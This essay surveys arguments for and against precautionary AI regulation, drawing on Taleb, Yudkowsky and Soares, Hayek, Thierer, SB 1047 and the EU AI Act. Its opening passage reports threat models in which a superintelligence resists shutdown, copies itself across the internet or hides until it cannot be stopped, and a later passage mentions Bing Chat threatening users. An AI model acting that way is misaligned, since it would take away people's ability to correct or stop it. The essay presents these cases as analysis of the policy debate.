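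The remaining condition is irreversibility. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, it can't get them back. But a model that nobody can recall causes ruin only if it can do catastrophic harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes how this might happen with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It might resist being switched off, spread copies of itself across the internet, or hide until it was too late to stop it. It might also run so much infrastructure that shutting it down would wreck civilisation.

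Druzin and his co-authors sort the possible outcomes of superintelligence by whether people keep control of it and whether its goals match theirs. Of the four combinations, they regard only loss of control over an AI with the wrong goals as catastrophic. So anyone who puts superintelligence in quadrant IV because of that outcome must think it plausible that somebody will build it, that people could lose control of it, and that its goals could be wrong. They can't establish these claims from the structure of the system without a view about what AI will be able to do.

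The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (Nielsen, 2024), he argues that AI could hasten their discovery even if it always obeyed its users. Once a recipe was discovered, nobody could make the world forget it. But he adds that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on existing defences, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm one that is immune. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that people in the debate think too narrowly about how an existential threat could arise, and she would count a widespread loss of human autonomy as one.

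Advocates of caution still have an argument even if AI does not meet the test for ruin. Taleb and colleagues say there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive. In such cases, precaution is one consideration that governments can weigh against others, including the benefits.

### The unpredictable path and the predictable end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, do make a forecast about what AI will become able to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that some facts about the future are easy to predict even when the details are not. A novice playing against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, has no idea what its next move will be but can be confident of losing. Their argument about AI goes roughly like this:

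1. Developers train AI systems without being able to specify their goals exactly, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that nobody intended.
2. It would pursue those goals using resources that people need to live.
3. People who tried to stop it would lose, even though nobody can say in advance how.

They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

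Chess ratings show how someone can predict the result without predicting the moves. Under the Elo system, which estimates players' strength from their past games, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a lead of 400 points the expected score is about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points it is 0.99. The formula contains no information about any particular move.

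But the forecast also depends on knowing that Stockfish is trying to win, that its win is our loss, and that both sides start with equal pieces. We also know its strength from thousands of earlier games, which makes the novice's defeat a risk in Knight's sense. There are no earlier contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from theory that it would want something incompatible with our survival, and that its advantage in intelligence would outweigh our head start in factories, weapons and control of the electricity supply. The head start matters because even a strong chess player can lose to a weak one after giving up enough pieces at the start.

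Yudkowsky and Soares claim to foresee extinction, which would be the most important effect AI could have. Their argument therefore doesn't rest on ignorance, and someone who accepts radical unforeseeability can't accept it. An accelerationist who replies that nobody can know AI would cause extinction is using unpredictability against them. That reply casts doubt on the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe.

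### From "unpredictable" to "dangerous"

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the narrower claim that nobody can predict in detail what a smarter agent will do. He offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

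The proof doesn't rule out predicting many of the decisions, or the ones that matter most. It also doesn't show whether the decisions would be harmful. Airline passengers can't predict how an expert pilot will handle a storm, but they expect to land safely because the pilot wants to land too. The chess novice is similarly unable to predict Stockfish's moves, but expects to lose because Stockfish's goal is to win.

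Advocates of caution usually connect unpredictability to danger by pointing out that people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. We need certain temperatures, breathable air and food, and most ways of rearranging the planet would take them away. If an AI could rearrange the planet and had no reason to preserve what we need, its unpredictability would be dangerous. Advocates who argue this way treat the AI's goals almost as if they were drawn at random from all possible goals. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for behaving helpfully, so the goals are not random, though nobody has shown that this would be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

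Yampolskiy's claim does more to support putting the burden of proof on developers. If nobody can predict what a system will do, nobody can show it is safe by checking each of its actions in advance. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that companies should have to show their AI products are safe before releasing them. They consider self-improving AI the most dangerous kind because it may lead to a point beyond which prediction becomes impossible. But engineers can sometimes guarantee limits on a system's behaviour without predicting it. For example, nobody can foresee every move the chess program Stockfish will make, but it can't move a piece off the board. Whether developers can place similar limits on an AI that writes code and uses the internet is an engineering question that Yampolskiy's proof doesn't settle.

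Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a halt to AI development on the grounds that AI "will become inscrutable and uncontrollable". The first property does not imply the second, because people might still be able to switch off a system they don't understand.

Sceptics often ask for a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and Nielsen gives three reasons why they may never get one. Any route to disaster that people can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing account would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. People who think of a plausible route may sensibly keep it to themselves.

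Nielsen also shows how badly an expert's intuition can fail. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Nielsen acknowledges that it is reasonable to ask for more than intuition. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they made specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. Nielsen's explanation for the lack of detailed scenarios is plausible, but we would also expect few convincing scenarios if there were no danger, so their absence is weak evidence for either side.

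### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though no treaty contains such a duty. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, and the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that the principle and the right together require states to regulate AI before scientists agree on how dangerous it is.

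Druzin and his co-authors cite several rulings in support. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring work on the seabed must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and inform the public about them. Druzin and his co-authors also cite a 1991 speech by Vanuatu's ambassador, who said of waiting for proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Small island states were then asking for action on climate change, before the science was as settled as it is now.

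The article acknowledges that the legal basis is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and some scholars think it covers only the environment. It is also unclear whether the principle obliges states to act or only allows them to. Amodio, writing in the *Italian Law Journal*, contrasts environmental governance, where uncertainty formally triggers action, with AI governance, which handles gaps in knowledge quite differently. Even precautionary AI law may target dangers other than extinction. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful* counts the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the principle, but Druzin and his co-authors object that the law doesn't directly confront the risk of extinction.

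Their argument also needs evidence that the threat is serious enough for the principle to apply. They rely on the alarm of AI experts, citing, for example, a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Expert opinion is some evidence, but the island states had more in 1991. Scientists then disagreed about how much human activity was warming the planet, but they had understood for decades how carbon dioxide traps heat. There is no comparably settled theory of how AI would cause extinction.

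Even if the legal argument succeeds, it doesn't require a halt to development. The rulings call for states to assess risks, share information and take appropriate measures, all of which a state could do while letting development continue.

### Calls to slow the pace

The case for slowing AI down can rest on the unpredictability of AI systems or on the speed of AI progress. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Druzin and colleagues quote, asked AI companies for a six-month pause. It warned of a race to build digital minds that "no one—not even their creators—can understand, predict, or reliably control". This warning relies on unpredictability, and it would apply to a system nobody understood even if AI advanced no further.

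Druzin and colleagues also warn that an AI might go from below human intelligence to far above it within months or even minutes, leaving very little time to work out how to control it. They accept that this may never happen, because each round of improvement might bring smaller gains than the last.

The two arguments support different measures. Independent evaluators inside AI companies would be useful whenever a developer might be surprised by its own system, whether progress is fast or slow. Coordinating the pace of progress across the industry makes sense mainly if AI would otherwise improve faster than people can test it and prepare for it. That is a forecast that could be wrong, and if progress slowed by itself, the case for coordination would weaken.

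### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers use the laws of motion to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but no theory of AI makes this possible. The third is personal judgement, and they see no good reason for governments to defer to it.

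A forecaster's past record doesn't help much either, because small probabilities are hard to check. If someone gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and every estimate is correct, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of them will happen. The chance of seeing no disasters falls below 5 percent, the usual threshold for a surprising result, only after about 300 such forecasts. Human extinction is a single case, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

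Advocates of caution reply that unreliable estimates are a reason to be more careful, as Taleb and colleagues argued about climate models. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators on AI neglect this rule. To ignore extinction, we would need confidence that its probability is extremely low, and unreliable estimates can't provide that.

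This reply is a good answer to anyone who treats an unknown probability as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that mistake. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and the reply doesn't show that governments should go further.

Disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe can matter for some policies and not for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost a million units. A law requiring companies to report accidents costs 1 unit and would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes, so it is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01 percent. A long halt to development costs 10,000 units and would prevent half of them, so it is worth having only if the chance is above 2 percent. If experts' estimates range from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, the reporting law is worth having under all of them, but the halt is worth having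 only under those above 2 percent.

If a precautionist gives the lowest and highest estimates equal weight, the average is about 5 percent, which favours the halt. But nearly all of that average comes from the 10 percent estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has shown such a number deserves any particular weight. To justify the halt, precautionists need reasons to take the high estimate seriously, such as evidence that AI systems resist control or a sound argument that a superintelligence would have dangerous goals. The reporting law needs much less support, because it would be worth having even if the highest estimate were 50 times too high.

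## The argument that early regulation will misfire

The accelerationist argument also depends on its second premise, that rules usually do more harm than good when lawmakers write them before anyone knows a technology's effects. Accelerationists who defend this premise often draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he was arguing against central planning and wasn't writing about AI.

### Hayek's case for a presumption of freedom

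In FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an extract from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek argued that even the wisest person has only a tiny part of the knowledge spread across a society. For example, a shopkeeper knows her customers and a mechanic knows his machines. Some useful knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something new. No planner can collect all of this, a difficulty economists call the knowledge problem. Hayek wrote that if people were omniscient, "there would be little case for liberty".

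He turned this into an argument about policy in a later essay. Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Freedom is valuable because it lets people do things that nobody could have predicted.
2. A restriction has a definite aim that everyone can see, but nobody can see what people would have done without it.
3. Officials who judge each restriction on its merits therefore compare a visible gain with an invisible loss, and they always overrate the restriction.
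4. So a society can stay free only if it treats freedom as a principle and rejects even restrictions that look worthwhile.

Hayek knew that the last step sounded extreme. He wrote that a successful defence of freedom "must therefore be dogmatic and make no concessions to expediency".

Judging restrictions case by case could leave society worse off. Suppose a government considers 100 restrictions, each with a visible benefit of 10 and a visible cost of 4. All of them pass a cost-benefit test, for a total net gain of 600. But suppose ten of them also each prevent an invention worth 100 that nobody foresaw. Losing those inventions outweighs the gain by 400, and the government made no mistake that it could have noticed.

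The result depends on the size of the hidden loss. If each lost invention were worth only 50, society would still gain 100 from the restrictions. Restrictions may also have hidden benefits. If five of them each happened to prevent an unforeseen disaster that would have done 200 in harm, the original loss of 400 would become a gain of 600. The second premise covers only the good things that people would have done with their freedom, but they could also have done unforeseen harm. Hayek answered that freedom will "on balance, release more forces for the good than for the bad". He called this a faith and a belief, and it doesn't follow from our ignorance.

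Even if the hidden losses are large, a dogmatic rule is not the only remedy. In the first example, the average hidden loss is 10 per restriction. A government that knew this could count an extra loss of 10 against every proposal. It would then reject all 100 but still accept a proposal with a visible benefit of 30. Hayek would probably object that nobody knows the right amount to add, and that officials under pressure to act would set it too low. That worry about politics is reasonable, but it makes the case for dogmatism depend on how officials behave as well as on what they can foresee.

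### The parallel with the ruin argument

Hayek's reasoning closely resembles the ruin argument of Taleb and his co-authors, although accelerationists use Hayek's and advocates of caution use Taleb's. Hayek thought that lost opportunities add up over many restrictions, even if each restriction looks reasonable, much as small chances of ruin add up over many gambles. Hayek and Taleb's group both reject case-by-case cost-benefit analysis because it repeatedly leaves out these small losses or risks. They would replace it with a rule that people should follow even when they can't see its point in a particular case.

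Both sides also put the burden of proof on their opponents. Taleb and his co-authors require developers to show that a technology with systemic effects is safe. Hayek wrote that freedom should need no justification in particular cases, so anyone who wants to restrict it has to justify doing so. If nobody can prove whether AI is safe, Taleb's rule favors restraint and Hayek's favors leaving developers free.

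The two rules differ in scope, however. Taleb and his co-authors apply theirs only to threats of ruin, while Hayek's covers nearly all coercion. Someone could consistently presume in favor of freedom in general and make an exception for ruin. Hayek did accept that freedom might bring "serious failure or relapse even for the majority" in return for a high probability of a net gain. But a society can recover from a relapse. His argument also relies on gains outweighing losses over many experiments, and ruin would end those experiments.

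### General rules and the limits of liability

Hayek exempted "the enforcement of general rules" from his argument, by which he meant rules of just conduct that apply to everyone, such as the rule against taking other people's property. The law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, seems to qualify as such a rule. Under it, lawmakers don't have to foresee how an AI system might hurt somebody, because a court can decide afterwards whether the company took reasonable care.

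Hayek's argument may therefore not apply to liability law, but liability law works badly for very large harms. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $20 million to remove the risk. A catastrophe on the scale that precautionists fear most might also leave no courts to hear a lawsuit.

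The scope of the exemption is also unclear. A law requiring anyone who runs a hazardous operation to report serious accidents could be as general as the law of negligence, and it would cover AI companies along with chemical plants. A law for AI developers alone would single out one industry, though it could still treat everyone in it alike. Hayek complained that earlier liberals had lacked principles "sufficiently definite to provide clear guidance", but he doesn't say in his own essay whether the exemption would cover such a law.

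A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2017) accepts much of Hayek's case but thinks Hayek overstates the link between ignorance and liberty. The blogger argues that even if everyone knew exactly how people would use their freedom, the case for freedom would still be strong, because a government that knew what people wanted might not give it to them. If this is right, some opposition to regulating AI doesn't depend on unpredictability, since a person who distrusts governments would oppose giving them more power over AI even if its effects were easy to foresee.

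Hayek considered even the wisest people ignorant, and this applies to the head of an AI company as much as to a regulator. He preferred private decisions because many people try different things, and when organisations that rest on mistaken beliefs fail, others replace them. This works well when a failed experiment mostly hurts the people who chose to take part, but less well when a few companies each release a product to hundreds of millions of people and strangers bear some of the harm.

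Hayek's knowledge problem also applies unevenly to AI. Millions of people discover uses for AI that no official could list. But a handful of firms hold most of the knowledge about how they train the most powerful models, what their tests found and what went wrong, and they could send much of it to a regulator. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against rules about what people may use AI for than against rules requiring companies to disclose what they know. He also wrote that we should improve institutions "to increase the chances of correct foresight", and disclosure might increase those chances.

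### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has done more than most to bring this way of thinking into technology policy. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argued that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with problems later, unless those who want to restrict an invention make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Cowen also uses Hayek, mainly to argue for benefits that nobody can foresee.

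Thierer's book opens with a quotation from Hayek, but his position is milder. He says it is "not an absolutist position", and he wants a rigorous benefit-cost analysis before any restriction. Hayek argued that such analyses always favour the restriction, because the losses it would cause are unknown and can't be counted. Thierer can accept exceptions that Hayek's dogmatic rule would seem to forbid, but he relies on a method that Hayek thought was biased. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog Thierer writes for, concedes that his principle and the precautionary principle share some shortcomings, and that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest.

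Thierer applied the idea to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). One reason he gives against precautionary rules is that problems are hard to foresee. He argues that such rules may target problems that never arise, and may also miss "harms that no one anticipated before the fact". Since "only experience and experimentation reveal certain problems", he prefers lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law, which deal with harms after they appear.

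This is a good reason to doubt that any list of prohibited harms will be complete, but an incomplete list can still prevent the harms that are on it. Experience comes too late when the harm is ruinous, and Thierer allows for this. In the essay, he would consider the strictest controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life and limb. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he gives a similar list but joins its items with "and". The difference matters for AI because the first list could justify precaution against an unlikely but catastrophic failure, while the second also requires a harm to be highly probable and immediate, which would exclude nearly all the dangers that precautionists worry about.

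In the magazine Communications of the ACM, Thierer and a co-author gave their clearest examples of how regulation can lead to deaths that are easy to overlook. Like Sunstein, they point to patients who die waiting for a useful drug. They write that up to 15,000 people died because American regulators were slow to approve misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, in the 1980s. They also cite a model of driverless cars in which a regulatory delay of 5 percent leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a delay of 25 percent leads to 112,400.

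These examples support Hayek's claim that officials may overlook the harm done by delay. But the driverless-car figures are a forecast of benefits, based partly on the expectation that such cars could prevent up to 90 percent of road deaths. Someone who makes that forecast can include the harm done by delay in a benefit-cost analysis. The argument that regulators should count such predictable benefits properly does not depend on unpredictability.

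The same article recommends that governments keep and expand the immunities that protect online intermediaries from liability for what other people do with their services. This fits awkwardly with its advice to rely on lawsuits after the fact instead of rules written in advance, because a company immune from those lawsuits would face neither.

Other opponents of precaution rely on predictions rather than on unforeseeability. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that most innovations are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks. They dismiss Elon Musk's warnings about AI as wrong. People who think AI is unlike most innovations will dispute these predictions. Opponents of precaution can also disagree about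 when to make an exception. Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power because a mistake could be catastrophic, whereas Thierer told the R Street Institute that nuclear power is the "ultimate example" of an industry that precaution ruined.

Recent American policy has also relied on reasons other than unpredictability. As Druzin and colleagues note, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which aimed to establish industry standards. The administration's stated priority in 2025 was American dominance in AI. This argument is about competition with other countries and would apply just as well to a technology with predictable effects.

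### The veto of SB 1047

The argument from unpredictability was more prominent in California in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whereas smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He wrote that "adaptability is critical as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a risky setting, and so applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

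Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wanted rules to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He noted that he had recently signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

If small models turn out to be dangerous, a law about large models will miss some dangers. That is a reason to widen the law or pass a second one, but it is a reason to reject the law only if a partial law is worse than none. Newsom suggested that it might be, because it could give the public a false sense of security and hold back useful innovation. He gave no evidence for either prediction in his veto message. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, refused to believe that the governor really objected to the bill for covering too little,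 and suspected that his motive was political ambition.

The bill's supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that experts believe catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". If so, a state that waits for evidence faces the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, when the need to control a technology is clear but controlling it has become difficult.

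### The European Union's AI Act

Critics of early regulation often cite the European Union's AI Act as a law that AI development outpaced. Druzin and his co-authors date the proposal to April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because the same model can write a poem, sort job applications and help to run a power station. Legislators added separate duties for these models before they adopted the Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the duties on high-risk systems before they took effect.

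The first part of this history supports Hayek. The drafters built their categories around the AI they knew, and within two years the most important AI products fell outside those categories. More careful drafting might not have helped much, because the knowledge the drafters needed did not yet exist.

The claim that the law has done more harm than good is harder to support. The legislators noticed the gap and filled it before the law took effect. The high-risk duties may have been postponed because they were premature, because companies lobbied well, or because officials needed more time to prepare. Preparing for these duties may already have burdened and worried companies, but since the duties are not yet in operation, they can't have produced the harm or benefits that people expect from enforcement.

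Thierer and his co-author say that Europe's more precautionary approach to the internet drove talent to other countries. The United States is well ahead of Europe in AI, but it also has deeper capital markets and attracts more skilled immigrants. Comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to regulation, let alone to a law that entered into force only in 2024. Critics have shown that people who write laws early can misjudge what they are regulating, but they haven't shown that the mistake did more harm than having no law would have.

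### Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers can also decide which models to regulate by measuring training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs while training a model. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

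where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the American one. Developers can work this out before training begins, which makes the measure attractive to lawmakers, since nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be.

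In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) objected that there was "no solid evidence" behind the American and European compute thresholds. The compute needed for a given ability can also fall. If better methods halved it every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A dangerous ability that now requires compute well above the American threshold could therefore soon require less than the threshold. Meanwhile, falling compute prices would push a growing number of ordinary models above it.

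These defects are real, but they were foreseeable. Researchers said that compute was a poor proxy for danger while governments were still debating the thresholds, and the example shows in which direction a fixed threshold will err. A lawmaker who expects this can require regular reviews. Whether lawmakers correct their mistakes in practice, and how they compare with companies in doing so, is a separate question.

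The damage also depends on what the law requires for models above the threshold. Suppose 20 models exceed it and only two are dangerous. If the law makes developers register them at a cost of 1 unit each, it wastes 18 units on harmless models. If it bans their release at a cost of 100 units each, it wastes 1,800. The same threshold might therefore be accurate enough for registration but far too crude for a ban.

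### Whether evidence should come first

This difference between light and heavy rules is central to the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy. In proposals published five days before Newsom's veto, Bommasani and colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They called for research into marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* observed that many people making such calls were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks.

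Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some effects, such as subtle bias, are also harder to measure than others. A record of success can mislead too, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

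They also warn that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in the company's campaign and said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 17 people who signed the proposals by Bommasani and colleagues had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the proposals did not disclose those ties.

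The history shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always mistaken. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco industry was trying to obscure it. No comparable evidence exists for the most extreme risks of AI. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the proposals carefully, but they don't make the reasoning wrong.

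Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules now because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

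Some of these measures would also fix a weakness in liability law. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover, because such a record can cause them to lose a lawsuit. Relying on lawsuits alone therefore encourages companies to keep poor records of facts that courts and researchers need. Documentation requirements would give companies much less choice about whether to record those facts.

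The AI Act, which critics cite as a case of regulating before the facts were known, also contains many of the rules that would help to establish them. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five more, while the United States had fully adopted only one.

Hayek's argument still applies in part to process rules. Casper and colleagues' claim that a registration rule would cost practically nothing is itself a prediction about the rule's effects. The prediction is plausible for the largest companies, which have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but less certain for small ones. Critics also fear that reporting requirements will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act. That would not have reassured Hayek, who thought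 each intervention gets people used to the principle behind it and so makes the next one seem necessary. But his objection would count against almost any new rule, however useful the information it produced.

The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also support transparency requirements and think a registry of capable models might help. Their most useful proposal is a blueprint that would match possible discoveries about AI to policy responses in advance. For example, people who disagree about whether AI will ever help amateurs make biological weapons could still agree on what the government should do if tests showed that it could. But the government would have difficulty finding out that such a condition had been met without the testing and reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want. The blueprint could also cover only dangers that somebody had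 thought of and that gave some warning before they did serious harm.

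## The argument from benefits nobody can foresee

Even a law that works exactly as its drafters intended can do harm if it delays a technology whose best uses nobody has thought of yet. Cowen made this case for AI in March 2023, in a blog post that The Free Press, an online magazine, later reprinted. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea what changes they would bring, and nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either.
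2. So every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is unlikely.
3. The calm that most living Americans have known is about to end anyway, and holding AI back would not preserve it.
4. AI offers immense benefits, while doing nothing may bring upheaval with nothing in return.
5. So society should take the plunge.

Cowen uses "the calm" to mean American dominance, which has kept Americans physically safe, and the absence of radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and he thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance.

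### Where the essay relies on forecasts

Cowen's points about printing and about specific scenarios rest on people's inability to foresee the future, but he also makes forecasts. He claims that the calm is ending and that AI will bring immense benefits. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", and he thinks AI could prolong American dominance and help people deal with other threats to humanity's survival. He allows that people can predict short-term effects, though imperfectly, which might cover his claim that the calm will end soon. But whether the good will outweigh the bad is the sort of long-term question that he says nobody can answer.

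Ignorance about what AI will do supports going ahead only when combined with the forecasts that AI is likely to be useful and that the alternative is not safe. Suppose a laboratory creates a new virus, and nobody can foresee what it would do outside. Every specific outcome is unlikely, but nobody would infer that the laboratory should release the virus, because nobody expects any good to come of that.

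Cowen gets some support from history. He counts the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and the religious wars of the seventeenth century among the effects of the printing press, yet he still thinks anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat". The example is convincing about printing but is weaker evidence about AI because, as Taleb and colleagues illustrated with Russian roulette, only survivors can point to a clean record.

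Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who doubted Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, replied to Cowen. He agrees that nearly every invention of the past 10,000 years did more good than harm, with a few exceptions such as biological weapons. But he argues that people could have foreseen some of the consequences. Someone who watched the first humans master fire could have predicted that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on. That prediction leaves out nearly everything in human history, but it is right about what mattered most for the other animals. The gods fear something similar in the version of the Greek myth of Prometheus that Mowshowitz learned, where they forbid humans to have fire and worry that humans will displace them.

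Cowen also suggests why intelligent people talk themselves into fearing extinction. He argues that because destroying is easier than creating, a story that ends in destruction is easier to tell than one in which everything holds together, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue. This is a reason to be wary of one's own pessimism, but if destroying really is easier than creating, actual destruction is also somewhat more likely. Mowshowitz adds that he has hardly ever heard a worried person reason the way Cowen describes.

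### Whether anyone can choose to stay put

Cowen himself raises the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that there is no "ongoing stasis" option. He argues that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do, so they may as well get some benefit in return.

Some readers rejected Cowen's account of the recent past. The economist Smith (2023) praised the post but thought that people had been living with truly radical technological change for over a decade. Mowshowitz noted that in his own lifetime people had gone from rotary telephones to spending most of the day on phones and computers. If they are right, AI is less of a break with the past than Cowen suggests, though he could still be right that nobody can stop the world from changing.

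But someone who gives up on halting progress can still favor slowing it. Mowshowitz accepted in 2023 that AI would keep advancing, and said that if everyone had to board some plane eventually, he would get to work on airplane safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing today and that two years of safety work would cut this to 2 percent. Staying on the ground has its own danger, which a successful flight would remove. If that danger is 1 percent a year, waiting two years and then flying carries a total risk of about 4 percent, so waiting is better. If it is 5 percent a year, the total is nearly 12 percent, so leaving now is better. Cowen's point about stasis can justify going ahead only when combined with estimates of the danger of waiting and the benefit of the safety work.

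He comes closest to giving one when he discusses China. He doubts that any international agreement is possible and expects that if America waits, it will face a "more Chinese" version of the problem of controlling AI. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that China could make real progress without imitating American work, and he points out that a race doesn't make the technology safer. Suppose, using figures he doesn't endorse, that AI would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if America built it and a 75 percent chance if China did. America might then be right to go ahead, but it would still be taking a 50 percent risk.

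Cowen has since put the burden of proof on the people who worry about AI. In a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, summarized in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state power to reduce an uncertain risk. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him from an interview with the magazine The Point as having "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world. This differs from the "radical agnosticism" of his essay, because a complete agnostic has no view about what to assume while the evidence is missing, whereas Cowen assumes that AI should go ahead. His distrust of the state, which he shares with Hayek, supports that assumption more than the unpredictability of AI does.

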